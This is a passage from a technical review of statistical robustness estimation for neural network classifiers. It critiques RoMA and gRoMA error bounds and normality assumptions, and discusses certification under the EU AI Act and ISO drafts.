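Log-normal fits also describe a population of inputs. For each image, a verification tool finds the smallest perturbation that can change the network's answer, and the tester fits a normal curve to the logarithms of these sizes. If the median size is 0.02 and the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5, a perturbation of 0.005 or less can change the answer for about 0.3% of images. Tests supported the log-normal shape for 11 of 12 networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but a later thesis from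 Leiden found the assumption too strong. Even a perfect fit would describe each image's worst case, not the probability of failure under random noise.

### Choosing a method

The best method depends on the failure probability the tester has to establish, their access to the network and how many times they can run it. The numbers of runs below are for one input or one target token.

| Failure probability | Access needed | Approximate budget | Method | Main risk |
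|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Labels | Thousands to tens of thousands of runs | Counting with an exact test | Stopping when the count looks good |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | Labels | Thousands to hundreds of millions of runs | Counting with an exact test | Running out of time |
| Below 1 in a million | Scores or logits | Tens of millions of runs | Multilevel splitting, compared with counting at a larger radius | Copies that never reach an isolated failing region |
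| Below 1 in a million | Scores or logits | Thousands of runs | Splitting one copy at a time, as a screening test | Too few moves, and rejection of good networks |
| Below 1 in a million, with most failures in a known direction | Scores, knowledge of the noise density and usually gradients | Thousands of runs | Importance sampling | A few heavy weights, or an estimate of zero |
| Any, for a small ReLU network | Weights | Minutes to hours of computation | Probabilistic verification | No answer within the time limit |
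| Rare outputs of a language model | Activations and final-layer weights | Tens of thousands of full runs, plus seconds to minutes per token | Quadratic Logit Decomposition or GA-AMLS | A wrong model of the activations |
| Below 1 in a million | Labels only | Thousands of runs | None. Report the upper bound from counting | Treating that bound as an estimate |

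## Combining scores across inputs and issuing a certificate

Someone who approves a classifier needs a robustness figure for all the inputs it will process, so testers average the scores of many inputs. Averaging reduces the random errors in single estimates but not the errors they share. If fitting a normal distribution makes every input's estimated failure probability a third of its true value, the average will also be a third of its true value. The average also depends on which inputs the tester leaves out.

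### Images without a score

In Levy and Katz's CIFAR-10 experiment, the average robustness scores of the ten categories ranged from 97.1% for cats to 99.4% for trucks. The overall average was 98.4%, or a failure probability of 1.6%. For 9.5% of the images, RoMA returned a failure notice instead of a score. Levy and Katz say the averages cover all 10,000 images but don't explain how they treated the failure notices. They can't have scored these images as zero, because the overall average would then have been at most 90.5%, so they probably left them out.

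The table shows how the true average depends on the robustness of the missing images.

| Average score of the missing images | Average score of all images | Average failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 98.4%, like the others | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 0% | 89.0% | 11.0% |

The last row is very unlikely, but the third row is plausible and would raise the average failure probability by half. If an image's perturbed copies spread over several labels, their scores often form a mixture that Box–Cox can't make normal, and the image is also likely to fail often. But about half of the failure notices may have been chance rejections, which are unrelated to robustness.

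Levy and Katz could have answered the question without running the network again. They already had 1,000 runner-up scores for each missing image, and the share of those scores above the failure threshold directly estimates that image's failure probability. The average of these estimates over 952 images would have a standard error of at most 0.05 percentage points from the random choice of copies.

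The missing images probably don't affect the ranking of the categories. If 9.5% of each category had no score, the missing trucks would have to be about 22 points less robust than the missing cats to cancel the difference between the averages. But Levy and Katz overstate how far apart the categories are. They call the standard deviations very small, but they are 8.8 points for cats and 4.3 for trucks, while the averages differ by only 2.3. The difference between the averages is reliable because each covers about 900 images, but the scores of individual cats and trucks overlap heavily.

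### Averaging over a category with gRoMA

gRoMA turns this kind of average into a formal method with an error bound. Levy and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Draw n images of one category at random.
2. Discard any that the network misclassifies without noise.
3. Run RoMA on each of the others.
4. Average the robustness scores.
5. Calculate an upper limit on the probability that this average is wrong by more than a chosen tolerance.

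They tested an image classifier with about 800,000 parameters, using 100 images per category. The averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. They put the probability of an error greater than 5 percentage points at less than 0.16% for ships and even lower for the other categories.

It is unclear what these scores measure. Levy and colleagues set δ to 0.07 and attribute this value to the original RoMA paper, but that paper used 0.6. Their formal definition also gives δ a different meaning, as the largest acceptable change in the original label's confidence score. A drop from 0.99 to 0.90 is then a failure even though the network still gives the right answer, while a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 is acceptable even though it can change the answer. The averages therefore can't be compared with those from the RoMA paper.

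The score also depends on the choice of images. For the airplane category, Levy and colleagues used only photographs of the Airbus A320-200, which also appears in the training data, and they expected a high score. Their result of 99.91% applies to that aircraft type, not to airplanes in general. The published algorithm has no step for images that receive a failure notice, and Levy and colleagues don't report how many there were.

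### The range in Hoeffding's inequality

gRoMA's error bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent values between a and b, the probability that their average misses the true mean by t or more in either direction is at most

2e^(−2nt²/(b − a)²).

A robustness score ranges from 0 to 1, so b − a is 1. With 100 images and a tolerance of 0.05, the bound is 2e^(−0.5), or about 1.21. Since no probability exceeds 1, this bound provides no information.

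Levy and colleagues obtained much smaller numbers by using a narrower range, five standard deviations on either side of the mean. Their 0.16% for ships implies a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, and so a range of about 86% to 113%. Scores cannot exceed 100%, but they can fall below 86%, and the calculation assumes that none do.

The gRoMA paper justifies the range by assuming a normal distribution, which has less than one value in a million beyond five standard deviations. Without that assumption, up to 4% of values can lie that far out. As evidence of normality, the paper cites the Anderson–Darling tests in the RoMA paper. Those tests were run on the runner-up scores of one image's perturbed copies, whereas gRoMA's range concerns the robustness scores of different images. Even if every image had normal runner-up scores, the robustness scores could have any distribution between 0 and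 1 across images.

Robustness scores this close to 100% can't be normally distributed unless they vary very little, because a normal distribution is symmetric and scores can't exceed 100%. The ships' average is 0.48 points below that maximum, less than a fifth of a standard deviation. A normal curve with that mean and standard deviation would put 43% of the images above 100%.

In the actual distribution, most images probably score very close to 100% and a few score far below. For example, if 90% of cat images had a robustness score of 100% and the other 10% had a score of 70%, the mean would be 97% and the standard deviation 9 points, almost exactly as in the RoMA experiment. All of the average failure probability would then come from the few weak images, and a sample of 100 would contain only about ten of them. If the weak images were rarer but had much lower scores, the sample could easily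 miss them, and its small standard deviation would make gRoMA's range too narrow.

Levy and colleagues could have obtained a valid bound of 0.16% by using about 1,430 images per category. Since 100 images took them less than 21 minutes, this would have taken about five hours.

A sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality gives a useful result even for 100 images. If the true average failure probability is p, the probability that a sample's average is q or less, for q below p, is at most e^(−nK), where

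K = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

For ships, q is 0.48%, so an error of 5 points would make p 5.48%. K is then 0.0396 and the bound is 1.9%, so the sample supports a 5-point tolerance at about 98% confidence. This is weaker than Levy and colleagues' figure but still reasonable. The calculation assumes that the images are a random sample and that RoMA's score for each is exact.

### A proposal for certificates

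Levy and Perl propose using RoMA and gRoMA to certify AI systems under the EU's AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from NIST. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. The developer then estimates an upper bound on the failure probability under those disturbances, and the system receives a certificate if the bound does not exceed the limit. A material change to the system or its conditions of use requires a new test.

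In their example of a car's emergency braking camera, the limit of 10⁻⁹ serves as a budget to be divided among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise. A disturbance that occurs less often can have a higher failure probability. A regulator could divide the budget like this:

| Disturbance | Share of driving time | Highest allowed failure probability | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
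| Sensor noise | 100% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Glare | 10% | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The contributions add up to 10⁻⁹. This sum leaves out combinations of disturbances, although glare on a scratched lens may be much worse than glare or a scratch alone. The draft standard on statistical robustness tests, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), requires developers to test meaningful combinations of disturbances as well as each one separately.

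The first stage is the more valuable part of the proposal because it requires an authority to state publicly how much risk is acceptable, and it works with any method of estimating the failure probability. Levy and Perl also argue that anyone can check a certificate by repeating the test. This is an advantage if the second tester uses a different method, since another normal fit would repeat the same error. Direct counting can refute a false certificate with relatively little computation. If a certified failure probability of 10⁻⁹ were correct, 10 million perturbed copies would have only a 1% chance of containing any failure, so a single failure would be strong evidence against the certificate.

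### How many images a limit of one in a billion requires

Levy and Perl write that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size for a limit of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, but they don't give the result. For errors in one direction and the full range of 0 to 1, it is

n = ln(100)/(2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

In gRoMA, n is the number of images, and each image needs its own set of perturbed copies. At the speed of Levy and Katz's experiment, the test would take about 16 billion years. The system would pass only if its estimated failure probability were exactly zero, because the upper bound is the estimate plus the tolerance, which here equals the limit. For the system to pass with an estimate of half the limit, the test would need four times as many images.

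Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are conservative and may keep sufficiently safe systems from being certified. With a limit of 10⁻⁹, no system would be certified. A developer could get a certificate from a small sample by using gRoMA's narrower range, but the certificate would depend on the robustness scores of different images being normally distributed.

The sharper form of the inequality reduces the requirement to about 4.6 billion images, provided that all the estimated failure probabilities are practically zero. Direct counting needs the same number of images, with one perturbed copy of each. A normal fit therefore reduces the number of copies per image but not the number of images. If the network always fails on one image in a billion, those failures alone use up the permitted failure probability, and no analysis of other images can rule this out. Certifying a system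 with fewer images requires an assumption about how robustness varies between images, in addition to the assumption about the scores of each image's copies.

### Certifying only the convenient cases

When scores are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl fall back on either exhaustive testing or narrowing the set of disturbances until the scores pass a normality test. They write that if no similar set of disturbances gives normal scores, the proofs behind the framework "break down" and RoMA can't support a certificate.

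Exhaustive testing is impossible for noise in images. At a radius of 0.04, each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 photograph can take up to 21 levels, which gives more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ combinations. When narrowing fails, direct counting and multilevel splitting are still options, although Levy and Perl call exhaustive verification the only one remaining.

Narrowing a certificate to fewer disturbances can exclude the ones that matter most. Suppose the scores are normal under sensor noise but not under glare, so the developer certifies the camera for sensor noise alone. If glare occurs during 5% of driving time and the network fails on one in 1,000 images with glare, the overall failure probability is at least 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 50,000 times the limit of 10⁻⁹, even if the certificate is correct for sensor noise.

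Such cases may be common, because a disturbance that pushes copies into regions with other labels makes both failures and non-normal scores more likely. A developer who keeps only the disturbances whose scores are normally distributed may therefore exclude many of the dangerous ones. Trying several narrower sets also gives the developer more chances to pass the normality test by luck.

Levy and Perl reply that the certificate must flag the regions it doesn't cover, and that high-risk uses may require full coverage or a documented acknowledgement of the gaps. They also suggest a monitor that detects when conditions leave the certified range and puts the vehicle into a safe state. This could work for a rare disturbance that the camera can reliably detect. It would work less well for glare, because drivers would often lose automatic braking when the sun is low. It would hardly work at all for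 typing errors, because users will keep making them.

Flagging the excluded conditions is much better than not mentioning them, but it doesn't show how dangerous they are. The developer can measure this by counting failures under those conditions, then report the result next to the certified figure. In the glare example, 10,000 images with glare would contain about ten failures.

Narrowing the range of disturbances after the test also undermines the separation between the two stages. The authority is supposed to choose the disturbances in advance, based on what the system will encounter. If the developer can change them because the scores failed a normality test, what the certificate covers depends on statistical convenience. The developer should therefore get the authority's approval for any change. ISO's draft takes a similar position. It allows testers to divide the conditions of use into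 regions, but they must justify the division so that it doesn't skew the evaluation, and the tests must cover as much of the intended conditions of use as possible.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, but it doesn't set a numerical limit on failures. It leaves measurement methods to be developed later, with the Commission's encouragement. Finck (2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and notes that they have received little attention.

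Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in their environment, and separately requires them to resist people who manipulate inputs to cause mistakes. A RoMA score is relevant only to the first requirement, because it measures failures under random noise.

Levy and Perl are right that the Act doesn't define acceptable risk in numbers, but it prescribes the form of the evidence more than they suggest. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, developers must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to their purpose. A failure probability with a limit fixed in advance matches this description well. The Act doesn't require fitting a normal distribution, and an exact binomial test would match the description equally well.

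These duties don't apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some in employment and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. They were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. A system that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, but a RoMA certificate doesn't create that presumption.

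ISO's draft standard on statistical robustness tests is international, not one of these European standards. ISO lists it as still under development, with voting on the draft closed.

The braking camera is an awkward example for the AI Act because Article 15 doesn't apply to it directly. Emergency braking needs approval under the EU's vehicle safety regulation, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex I*, an online edition of the amended list, places that regulation in Section B, and the Act influences Section B products through their own laws. For farm vehicles, for example, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts more detailed rules, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of the Act's final chapter. A carmaker would therefore need to persuade a vehicle approval authority that a RoMA certificate is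 good evidence.

### What a report should state

A reader can judge a fitted estimate only if the report describes the test in enough detail. The table lists what to include, with examples from an imaginary test of 500 images. The estimate is for the single image in the earlier example, which had a mean runner-up score of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.06.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
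| Failure | The definition and threshold | Runner-up score above 0.60 |
| Perturbations | The distribution, the radius and any excluded conditions | Uniform noise of radius 0.04 per pixel value; glare not tested |
| Inputs | How the tester chose them, and how many the network misclassified | 500 random test images, 30 misclassified and left out |
| Copies | The number per input, and whether the tester fixed it in advance | 1,000, fixed in advance |
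| Normality test | The test, cut-off, result, transformation and number of attempts | Anderson–Darling, cut-off 0.15, p-value 0.36, no transformation, first attempt |
| Dropped inputs | The number without a score, and their counted failure rate | 45 of 470 images, 3% |
| Estimate | The failure probability and its 95% range | 1 in 3.5 million, range 1 in 1.1 million to 1 in 12 million if the scores are normal |
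| Direct count | The number of failures and the upper bound from counting | None in 1,000 copies, so below 0.3% |
| Extrapolation distance | The z-scores of the threshold and of the highest sampled score | 5.0 and 3.2 |

The extrapolation distance is the gap between the highest sampled score and the failure threshold, which is 1.8 standard deviations in the example. Another measure of how far the estimate goes beyond the data is the expected number of failures in the sample, which is the estimated failure probability multiplied by the number of copies. Here it is 0.0003, so the sample provides almost no direct evidence about failure. If it were 10 or more, the tester could count failures instead and check the curve against them.

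A report that averages scores over many inputs should also give the lowest scores and the number of inputs below the required level. An average of 99% can mean that every image fails on 1% of its copies, or that one image in a hundred always fails. The error bound on the average should use the full range of 0 to 1, and the report should state whether the bound includes the errors in the individual fits.
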